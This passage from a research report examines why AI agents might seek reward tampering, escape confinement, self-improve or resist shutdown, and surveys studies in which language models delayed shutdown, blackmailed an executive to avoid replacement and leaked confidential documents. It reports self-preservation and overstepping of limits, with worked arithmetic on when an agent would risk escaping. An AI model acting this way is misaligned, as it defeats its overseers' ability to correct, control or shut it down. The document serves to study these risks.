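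*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a big heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick will probably be fine, but a hard search for the apple that scores best on a faulty test may turn up the rotten one. The paper also describes the method as risky to tune, because a smaller *q* seems to improve performance right up to the point of failure, which can be sudden. In the sealed machine's case, the chance of a breakout is still only one in 100 when *q* is one in 10,000, but a breakout is certain if the operators keep lowering *q* until only the best plan is left.

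The risk also builds over time. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes 1,000 such choices a day has about a 1% chance of breaking out each day and a better than even chance of doing so within 100 days. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A quantilizer's behaviour depends on which actions are ordinary under its base distribution, γ. MIRI replied to Armstrong that a quantilizer won't hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre under γ. That reply is fair if γ is drawn from mathematicians' plans, but less so if it is drawn from the plans of an AI company's staff, who train powerful optimisers as part of their normal work. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds another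 agent. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the random-goal results apply again if every available option is equally likely under γ.

Quantilizing can also protect an agent from a misleading score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that learns from rewards, a few of which are wrong, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. The quantilizing version visits every state, then picks a random state whose reward is above some threshold and stays there. If one state in 100 has a false reward, the best threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true rewards are spread evenly over that scale, about ten states with true rewards pass the threshold along with the false one. The agent then settles in the state with the false reward roughly one time in eleven, whereas a maximiser always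 chooses that state if its reward is the highest.

### Taking over the reward signal

An agent might also produce a false reward deliberately. Goals that concern only the inside of a machine are the easiest to satisfy for a chess program whose search contains only board positions. But if an agent's goal is a high number in its own memory, and it understands that its memory is a physical object, it could write the number there itself. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

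Menezes expects any sufficiently advanced AI outside an evolutionary process to become inert. He argues that once it can rewrite its own utility function, it will make its goal trivially easy to achieve and then stop acting. Such a machine would have no need to leave its computer.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro predicted nearly the opposite for a chess machine whose goal is to win games and which uses a counter in memory only to record its wins. The machine could work out that raising the counter directly would give it a higher count but fewer wins, so it would choose not to and would protect itself against doing so.

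The two predictions concern different goals, and Omohundro agreed that a machine told to maximise the counter itself could do so without playing. The remaining question is whether that machine would stop acting once the counter reached its maximum.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to change what comes through. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to report the top reward of 1 at every step. It does so at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds

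$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If it expects 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. An agent that wants to see some goal achieved uses the box to show itself the goal, and an agent that wants to predict its inputs feeds itself a dull, predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, since it can't learn anything from inputs it wrote itself.

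The agents so far have been immortal. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their example, the program either stays intact or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The reward is 1 whenever the program is intact, so maximising reward is the same task as preserving the program. The ideal reward-seeker therefore behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

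This agent can also defend itself better than the others, because it has to falsify only one number and can still watch the rest of the world. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace what they see, so they cannot see danger approaching. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before switching on the box.

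The proof covers an idealised agent that knows its environment completely, and it doesn't establish how much that agent would do to survive. If nobody ever threatened the sealed computer, the agent might well do nothing. How far it goes to reduce a small risk depends mostly on its time horizon. Suppose the agent collects a reward of 1 each day, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone permanently stops the supply. If it cares about all future days equally, it expects about 100 days of reward. Reducing the daily risk to 0.1% raises this to about 1,000 days, and reducing it to 0.01% raises it to about 10,000. Each improvement adds more days than the last, the reverse of what happens with the one-theorem machine. But if the agent cares only about the next 30 days, the first reduction raises the expected reward from 25.8 days to 29.5, and further precautions can add less than half a day.

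A limit on the reward at each moment therefore doesn't limit the goal if the moments never end. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used a similar point to forecast catastrophe in their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera that passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is whatever number the camera reads. It can easily test them by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. When the reward goes up, the agent learns that its reward depends on what is in front of the camera, not on the number on the box.

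From then on, the agent's goal is to keep a "1" in front of the camera, and it can always use more energy to make that slightly more certain. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the expected result is that the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

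The forecast assumes that the agent takes the hypothesis about the camera seriously, expects to lose little by testing it, plans far ahead, and can defeat the people who try to stop it. Cohen accepts that some agents would not meet these conditions. For example, an agent that had only ever seen chessboards might never consider that its reward came from a memory cell.

The sharpest dispute is over Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope's view that a system trained by reward need not want reward. One critic of the forecast described a monk who can guess that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because he knows they would change what he wants. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must test ideas about where the score comes from and then pursue the score, which he argues amounts to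 deliberately seeking reward.

The reply shows that a capable agent must be able to treat a score as its goal, but not that it will value the score above everything else. People who are good at unfamiliar games work out the scoring and try hard to win, but most of them will still stop playing to eat dinner. However, AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes reward among the goals a trained system might end up with, because trying to get reinforced is arguably the strategy that training reinforces most. Neither argument settles how a particular system will turn out.

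Pope pointed out that an AI with no interest in reward might still have reason to control the button that delivers it, because later rewards could change its values. If so, the operator has to guard the button whether or not the AI is interested in reward. This applies only while training continues, because once developers freeze a language model's weights, there is often no reward signal to seize. The model might still have learned to look for something that resembles a reward signal.

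Designers can try to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, distinguishes between an agent that changes the rule for calculating its reward and one that falsifies the information the rule receives. For the first problem, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends an agent that judges every possible future by its current reward rule. It gains nothing by rewriting the rule, just as the theorem-prover gained nothing from a patch that would make it value limericks. For the second, Bill Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the goal should refer to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw inputs. Such an agent sees no value in a delusion box, because the box changes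 what it sees without changing what it believes is out there. The model has to be accurate, and Hibbard notes that errors in it can be a more immediate danger than wireheading.

These designs keep the machine working for the operator, but they also remove one way it could become satisfied. A machine built to prove many theorems might, if it can fool itself, stop at a large false count and then need only to protect that count. A machine that counts only real theorems still expects to prove 10,000 of them outside its confined environment.

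### An intelligence with nothing it wants

The neuroscientist Ed Boyden doubted that high intelligence would bring much motivation with it. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), he questioned predictions that intelligent machines would design ever more intelligent ones. He found it just as plausible that such a machine would resemble Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous mind and mostly sits around complaining. He suggested that a really advanced intelligence might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead.

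Boyden also worried that such a machine would see more possibilities as its intelligence grew, which might distract it or leave it unable to choose. Another worry was that something that imitates the satisfaction of a motive could hijack that motive, as drugs and even e-mail do in people. He contrasted the runaway process with what mathematicians call a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged. Repeatedly halving a number, for example, brings it ever closer to zero, and half of zero is zero. A society could settle into a similar state, with everybody watching videos forever. To avoid this, he thought, designers would have to build in motivation that keeps pace with intelligence.

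Boyden is right that intelligence alone doesn't supply a goal. Bostrom drew support for the same view from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But this view counts against Boyden's despairing machine. The belief that the sun will burn out makes a project pointless only to an agent that wants its results to last for billions of years. A machine that wants a proof by Friday can know that the sun will burn out and still keep working. Even choosing to play video games requires preferring them to doing nothing.

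A machine with no desires would be content, and the on-request machine comes close to this between requests. Developers don't usually set out to build such a machine, since they train systems to finish tasks and customers pay for finished work. Even a modest motive can give a machine a reason to protect itself. If Boyden's machine wanted to play video games for the rest of its existence, it would need electricity that whole time.

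## Curiosity and self-improvement as goals

Some designers already build in a limited form of the motivation Boyden wanted. Reinforcement-learning researchers sometimes reward an agent for exploring or learning, apart from any outside task, and call this intrinsic motivation. Their reason is usually practical. An agent in a maze may get no reward until it reaches the exit, and a bonus for exploring gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

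A machine built to prove as many theorems as possible would seek more computers because they would yield more proofs. A curious machine might explore outside its computing environment even if it had no further use for what it found. Whether it would do so depends on exactly what its designers reward.

### Rewards for surprise

The simplest curious agent carries a model that predicts what will happen next, and it earns a reward whenever the model is wrong. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, as

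$$r_t=\lVert \theta_t(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

Here $\theta_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's prediction of the state that follows action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows, and the bars measure the distance between the two. As the model learns about a place, its prediction errors there shrink, so the agent earns more reward by moving on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave agents only this reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents were not rewarded for points and got no signal that a game had ended. One version still scored more than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so curiosity happened to earn points.

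The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they had no evolutionary history and nobody had rewarded them for surviving. Losing the last life sent them back to the start, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well. If dying had opened an unseen level instead, the same reward would have favoured dying. These agents had learned only about restarts, but an agent that understood what an off switch does would expect no more surprises after being switched off, and so would have a reason to avoid it.

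An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can end up watching a television showing static forever. Each picture is unrelated to the last, so the agent's predictions never improve and the reward never falls. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control into a maze, and showed that the agent could use it to reward itself without making progress through the maze. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

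Suppose an agent's reward equals its prediction error, and it can either watch coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, or study a puzzle. Its best guess for each toss is 0.5, so it is always wrong by 0.5. Its error on the puzzle starts at 1 and halves with every visit. By the third visit, the reward for the puzzle is 0.25 and the reward for the coin is still 0.5, so the agent goes back to the coin and stays there.

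The sealed computer probably has a random-number generator, which would be as good a source of surprise as a coin. A machine fixated on it would have little reason to look for surprises elsewhere. It would still have a reason to protect its electricity, because the generator would keep producing noise for as long as it had power.

Rewarding an agent for novelty instead of prediction error helps only partly. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that such an agent can escape a screen that flips at random between a few pictures and still be trapped by one that shows an endless series of new ones. On a sealed computer, a program that counts upwards might trap an agent that treated every number as new.

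### When there is nothing left to learn

Schmidhuber's other proposal of 1991 was to reward the agent for becoming less wrong. If $e(\theta_t)$ is the model's error on an observation before it learns from it, and $e(\theta_{t+1})$ the error afterwards, the reward is

$$r_t=e(\theta_t)-e(\theta_{t+1})$$

Once the agent has settled on 0.5 as its guess, the coin gives no reward. The puzzle gives rewards of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, but their total never exceeds the agent's initial error of 1. A finite world therefore contains only a finite amount of this reward, unless the agent forgets what it has learned.

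Such an agent could stay busy indefinitely by forgetting. It might learn one puzzle, forget it while learning another, and then be rewarded for learning the first again. Bhaskara and Wang object that Schmidhuber's rewards depend only on the latest observation and leave out what happens to earlier learning. They start from a reward based on the change in error over everything the agent has seen, so that forgetting cancels the reward for relearning. This is slow to compute, so they approximate it as the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when the model has learned all it can. In a small grid world, the model learned faster and became more accurate with this reward than with rewards for raw error or for visiting rarely seen places.

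When the agent has learned everything in its world, every action inside it brings zero reward. An agent that acts from habit then has no signal favouring any action, and might repeat itself or wander. An agent that plans ahead and suspects there is something to learn outside has a reason to look, because even a small chance of learning something is better than none.

This makes the machine harder to deter as it learns. Suppose the outside world offers 1,000 units of learning and operators wipe any machine they catch leaving. With 500 units left to learn inside, the machine leaves only if the chance of capture is below 50%. With 10 units left, it leaves unless the chance is at least 99%, and with none left, only certain capture deters it. The one-theorem machine, by contrast, has the least reason to leave once it is sure of its proof.

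A penalty for effort can still make the curious machine inactive. If searching for an exit carries a penalty of one unit and has a one in 10,000 chance of earning 1,000 units, the expected gain is only a tenth of a unit, so the machine does better by not searching.

A theorem-prover may never run out of mathematics to learn, but its memory is limited. Bhaskara and Wang note that a model of limited size stops improving while there is still something to learn, and that their reward then treats the remainder as noise. The machine would then be bored even though many problems remained unsolved. If it understood why, it would want more memory, which would also give it a reason to enlarge its confined environment.

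### What an open door is worth

Empowerment is a reward for being able to make a difference. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits the idea to Klyubin and colleagues in 2005. An agent's empowerment in state *s* is the largest amount of information that its actions could carry about what it observes next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s),\qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)$$

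*A* is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and *S′* is the state it observes afterwards. *I* is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is high when many different states could follow, and the second is high when the result remains uncertain after we know the action. The maximum is over *p*(*a*), the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. A screen of static adds nothing to empowerment, because the pictures vary just as much whatever the agent does.

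If every action has a certain result, the second entropy is zero and empowerment depends only on the number *N* of distinguishable states that the agent can reach:

$$\mathcal{E}=\log_2 N$$

An agent that can reach 16 states has 4 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach 1,024 has 10. Extra actions that have the same effect don't increase empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. It has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as an agent with two actions that have different effects.

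If opening a network port increases the number of states the sealed machine can reach from 16 to 1,024, its empowerment rises by 6 bits before it has sent anything. An empowerment-seeking machine has a reason to open the port even if it never uses the connection, because its designer has made having options the goal. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, had to ask how many randomly drawn goals would favour having more options. Shutdown would leave the machine with one state and 0 bits, so it also has a reason to avoid shutdown.

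An agent that maximizes empowerment won't necessarily go through an open door. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such an agent may stay in a small area if it can switch between many states there. Suppose a door locks behind the agent once it passes through, and there are 512 states on each side. The agent has 10 bits of empowerment in the doorway, where it can reach all 1,024 states, and 9 bits on either side, so it would stay in the doorway and keep the door from closing. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) applies the idea to agents that can alter their surroundings, which might build a second door.

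An agent that seeks empowerment is also more cautious than one that counts theorems, because each doubling of its options adds only one bit. Suppose a machine has 4 bits of empowerment inside, would have 10 bits outside, and would be deleted if its escape failed. It should try to escape only if its chance of success is above 40%. Even if about a million states lay outside (20 bits), it would need a chance above 20%. The many-theorem machine from the beginning of this report would try with a chance of just over one in a thousand.

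Operators have several ways to limit the attraction. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) stresses that an agent's influence counts toward empowerment only if the agent can observe it. A port that let the machine send messages but never showed it any result would therefore add nothing. A sensor with only 1,024 possible readings also caps empowerment at 10 bits, unless the machine can fit itself with a better one. Only states within the machine's planning horizon count, so a door that takes too many steps to reach would not raise its empowerment.

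Real agents would also have to estimate empowerment, because calculating it exactly takes a great deal of computation. An estimate learned entirely inside a sealed computer might leave out the outside world, which the agent would never have observed.

### Improving oneself, or refusing to

A machine might also grow by becoming more capable where it is. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro reasoned that a machine has a strong motive to improve itself because the benefit lasts for the rest of its existence. A prover that finds ten theorems a day will find 1,000 in 100 days. If it spends the first day doubling its speed, it will find 1,980. If it had only two days left, doubling its speed this way would gain it nothing. He doubted that locking a machine out of its own code would do much to prevent self-improvement, since an intelligent system would treat the lock as a problem to solve. *Won't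 AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost anything.

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, used the usual argument for AI risk to dispute this conclusion. He argues that an AI considering an improved successor has the same reason to fear it that people have to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs.

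In Salib's main example, designers reward an AI for making paperclips. It learns to make them by bending metal and comes to care about bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but to the original machine it is a dangerous rival for metal, because the same reward led the two machines to want different things. Salib cites an experiment in which designers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they later became plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

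Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends, on his account, on the order in which it acquires three abilities:

- improving itself
- recognising the danger
- giving a successor its own goals, which is the alignment problem seen from the machine's side

An AI will improve itself if it can do so before it recognises the danger, or if it has solved alignment and so removed the danger. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is easiest, self-improvement is harder and alignment is hardest, because most people can follow the argument, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

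The ranking seems plausible, but an AI can recognise a danger without acting on it. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain why an AI should fear an improved one. This shows that GPT-4 could follow the argument, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had goals it would protect. A system that takes its aims from a prompt may lose little if its successor has different aims.

An AI that refuses to improve itself isn't necessarily content, either. Salib suggests that such AIs might sabotage human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code, because a better model built by people would also threaten them and probably replace them. An AI on a sealed computer would have to get out to do this.

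His argument also gives a machine little reason not to acquire hardware. He considers running the same program on faster hardware fairly low-risk, though he thinks a very large speed-up might still change a machine's priorities. The AI in his example may have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, but the sealed theorem-prover would only need to reach existing computers. If it predicts that rewriting itself would change its goals, adding memory may look like a safer way to prove more theorems.

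### How safe an improvement has to be

If a successor with a different goal is worth nothing to the machine, losing its goal is as bad as being caught and wiped during an escape, so the same arithmetic applies. A many-theorem machine that could go from 1,000 theorems to 10,000 by improving itself should do so if it has a better than 10% chance of keeping its goal. A one-theorem machine that could only become slightly more certain of its proof would need to be almost sure of keeping its goal. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for machines with open-ended goals, which have the most to gain from improving.

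How likely the goal is to survive depends on the kind of change and on whether the machine can check the result. Writing a better search tool doesn't change a model's weights and probably doesn't change its goals, but retraining could change both. In a forum version of his argument, Salib replies that a system whose values had drifted would not want to change back, and that it might need to understand its own internal workings to notice the drift in time. A machine that built its successor as a separate program could test it first, but a clever successor might recognise the test, a problem human developers also face.

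It also matters whether the goal requires the machine to do the work itself. A machine whose goal is for theorems to be proved might let a better prover take over, but if its goal is to prove them itself, even a perfect copy is a competitor. Salib expects the second kind of goal to be the default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens anywhere in the world.

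Researchers could test some of this by offering a model two upgrades that raise its performance equally: a new tool, and retraining that would change its stated aims. If the model preferred the tool, and still did when they reworded the offer, that would support Salib's argument.

### Who supplies the aim

In 2003 Schmidhuber described a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, that avoids Salib's problem. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, the machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases expected utility. It evaluates each rewrite using its current utility function, which its designers supply at the start, so a rewrite that changed its goals would normally fail. But for most useful changes to a real AI system, nobody can prove in advance that they will help.

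Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. They started with a single coding agent, built around a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated the same steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
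2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark. Its improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. When the researchers used the same agent to write every change, progress soon tapered off, so the agents had become better at improving agents.

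The researchers set the goal of self-improvement. They chose the benchmarks, instructed each parent to improve itself, and wrote the rules for selecting parents, which the agents could not change. Those rules also encouraged novelty by making an agent with few offspring more likely to be picked, whether or not it had any desire to explore. Relying on tests also meant losing the protection that a Gödel machine's proofs would provide, because a higher coding score does not show whether an agent's goals have changed.

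Later systems let agents change more of the process. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several, including Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a software problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. Natural selection favors something similar, but people chose the Huxley-Gödel Machine's criterion and can replace it.

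In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for proposing improvements editable as well. Their system learned to keep records of its performance and notes on what had worked. On a test of predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, its score rose from 0 to 0.71, though part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. The improvement procedure it had developed on paper review and robotics also raised the score on grading mathematics from 0 to 0.63 in 50 attempts, while the original procedure produced no gain. The main experiments kept the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents fixed. Everything ran inside sandboxes with limits on time, memory and computing power.

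AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said "people still set our research priorities". These are the companies' own accounts, but they describe the same division of labour as in the laboratory experiments.

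None of this requires a system to want to improve. Nothing in the Darwin Gödel Machine's design would give an agent a reason to object if the researchers stopped the run after 40 rounds instead of 80. But an agent could acquire a reason to expand while working on a task, because more time or memory might raise its score. If a version found a way to get more of either and the tests didn't penalise it, the loop would keep that version.

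The division of labour may not last. Zhang and colleagues propose letting future systems generate their own tasks, and report early experiments in which the system also adjusted how it selected parents. If a system set its own tasks and graded its own results, people would have supplied only the first aim, and operators could no longer tell what it was trying to do from the instructions they gave it.

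## Why some language models resist being shut down

Operators already face a mild version of this problem. In safety tests since 2025, researchers have given language models simple tasks and then announced a shutdown. Some models prevented or delayed it, although nobody had told them to protect themselves. News reports, such as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, have asked whether the models are developing a "survival drive". There are at least four possible explanations, and each makes a different prediction:

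- The model is trying to finish its task, and shutdown is in the way. If so, it should stop resisting once the task is done.
- The model is trying to follow its instructions but can't tell whether finishing or shutting down matters more. If so, a plain statement of priority should end the resistance.
- The model is imitating human writing, in which people and fictional computers usually fight for their lives. If so, its resistance should depend on how closely the situation resembles such a story.
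- The model values its own survival as a final goal. If so, it should resist even when it has no work to do, and resist harder if the shutdown is permanent.

These explanations can overlap, since a model might have learned by imitating human writing either to value survival or just to finish what it starts.

### Palisade's arithmetic test

In what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive study so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

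According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message also told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when the message said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

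*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a higher peak for the same study, 97%, and says it occurred under explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade tested versions with its instructions in the user's message and in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test.

Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to prefer being interrupted. He compares a model to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk, but whose preference changes when Thorstad asks him to drop it, and he does. GPT-5 and o3 also generally complied when asked, but Grok 4 mostly didn't.

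Grok 4's results are hard to attribute to confusion. A student who has been told to hand in her paper at the bell, even if it's unfinished, and keeps writing after the bell probably cares more about finishing than about the rule. Telling Grok 4 that it could leave the work unfinished made little difference, but telling it which instruction ranked higher made a very large one. This suggests that Grok 4 understood the request but gave the task more weight.

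Palisade also varied what the shutdown would mean. According to TRT World, models resisted more often when the researchers told them "you will never run again". Valuing survival could explain this increase, but an agent that cared only about its task might also resist more, because a permanent shutdown removes any chance of finishing later. The increase also fits the imitation account, since the warning makes the situation more like a story about death.

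ScienceAlert reports that some of the models, when asked, answered that they had avoided shutdown to finish the maths problems. Their answers are weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason caused it.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Palisade ran an earlier version of the test in 2025, and its figures are separate from the later study's. In that version, described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it in OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

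Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, built a similar test in response. They ran several versions of it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade had, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to request another problem, which triggered the shutdown. If the model looked at a file first, they counted that as a failure, even if it then shut down.

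| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown outranks everything else, and it should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will then replace it | 100% |

The instruction to keep requesting problems fixed a misunderstanding. Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the shutdown notice, apparently because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown. When Gemini did not comply despite the earlier warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle.

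The team then removed the conflict by asking for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied every time, and so did o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 500 runs each. An agent that wanted only to complete its task, like the one-theorem machine, would have no reason to refuse once the task was done.

A model that never fails in 1,000 runs may still have a failure rate above zero. If a model failed with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs would be $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. These results are therefore compatible with failure rates of up to about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the OpenAI models. The team expected that more runs or a modified test might bring the resistance back.

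Their tests also left out Grok 4, the model in which Palisade later found the most persistent resistance. Palisade's instructions had already reduced o3's rate of resistance to 2%. The two sets of results are therefore closer than they first appear. Clear instructions work very well on some models and much less well on at least one.

A Palisade researcher later wrote that he and Nanda agreed that the models resisted shutdown mainly because they were trying to complete their task. He said Palisade had never claimed they were trying to survive. He added that the instruction giving shutdown top priority had not eliminated resistance in every model, and that researchers who search long enough can find a prompt to produce or remove almost any behaviour. How hard they had to search therefore matters, and he said Palisade had found its first case of resistance on about the second attempt.

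### Whether the source of the goal matters

After the exchange, people still disagreed about what the result means. One critic of the DeepMind reply argued that ambiguity did not explain it. The critic thought the models had recognised that staying on would help with their task, as means-end reasoning predicts, but had then given more weight to an explicit instruction. A model would not need a lasting desire to survive, because it could work out anew in each session that being switched off would interfere with its task.

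The DeepMind side answered that a goal from a prompt is much easier to manage than one the model has in every context. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, an operator can add "always let us turn you off" and expect the model to comply, whereas a model with a goal of its own might ignore that instruction.

This seems right about shutdown, since the sentence worked on three models. The critic replied that an operator has to think of each unwanted action in advance. For example, an instruction to accept shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its users to the authorities. DeepMind proposed a broader instruction never to do anything that the model's creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed. That covers far more cases, but the model then has to judge what they would disapprove of, and it may judge badly when a disapproved action would help it complete its task.

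### Models facing replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers recorded whether each model tried to blackmail him.

In the first version, the instructions gave the model the goal of serving American interests, and its replacement would have the opposite goal. In the second, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails promised that its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. A third version used a different scenario, set at a military contractor whose plans conflicted with the model's goal. The emails guaranteed that the model would not be replaced, and an apparent competitor then asked it for confidential documents.

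The rates for some of the models, each from 100 runs, were:

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaks: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 runs.

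Averaged over all 16 models, the blackmail rate was 62% with a goal conflict and 33% without one. GPT-4.1 seems to act only for its assigned goal, since it blackmailed the executive in 80 of 100 runs when replacement threatened that goal and in none when it had no such goal. Claude Opus 4 is much harder to explain this way, because it blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs even though it had no unfinished assignment and a successor with the same priorities was ready to take over.

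Anthropic found that some models in these runs hardly considered the replacement and argued that losing them would be bad for the company. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities. A few wrote sentences such as "Self-preservation is critical". Anthropic thought the behavior probably came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario, but couldn't say how much each contributed.

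*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) described the research as testing whether models would carry out malicious plans "to ensure their continued existence". That description fits the blackmail runs better than the leaks. A desire to survive can't explain why all 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% to 100%, when nothing threatened them and leaking would not increase their influence at the company.

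The content of the goal mattered too. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's plans but with no threat of replacement. The model leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. This supports Thorstad's earlier point that we can't predict an agent's behaviour from one incentive without knowing what else it values.

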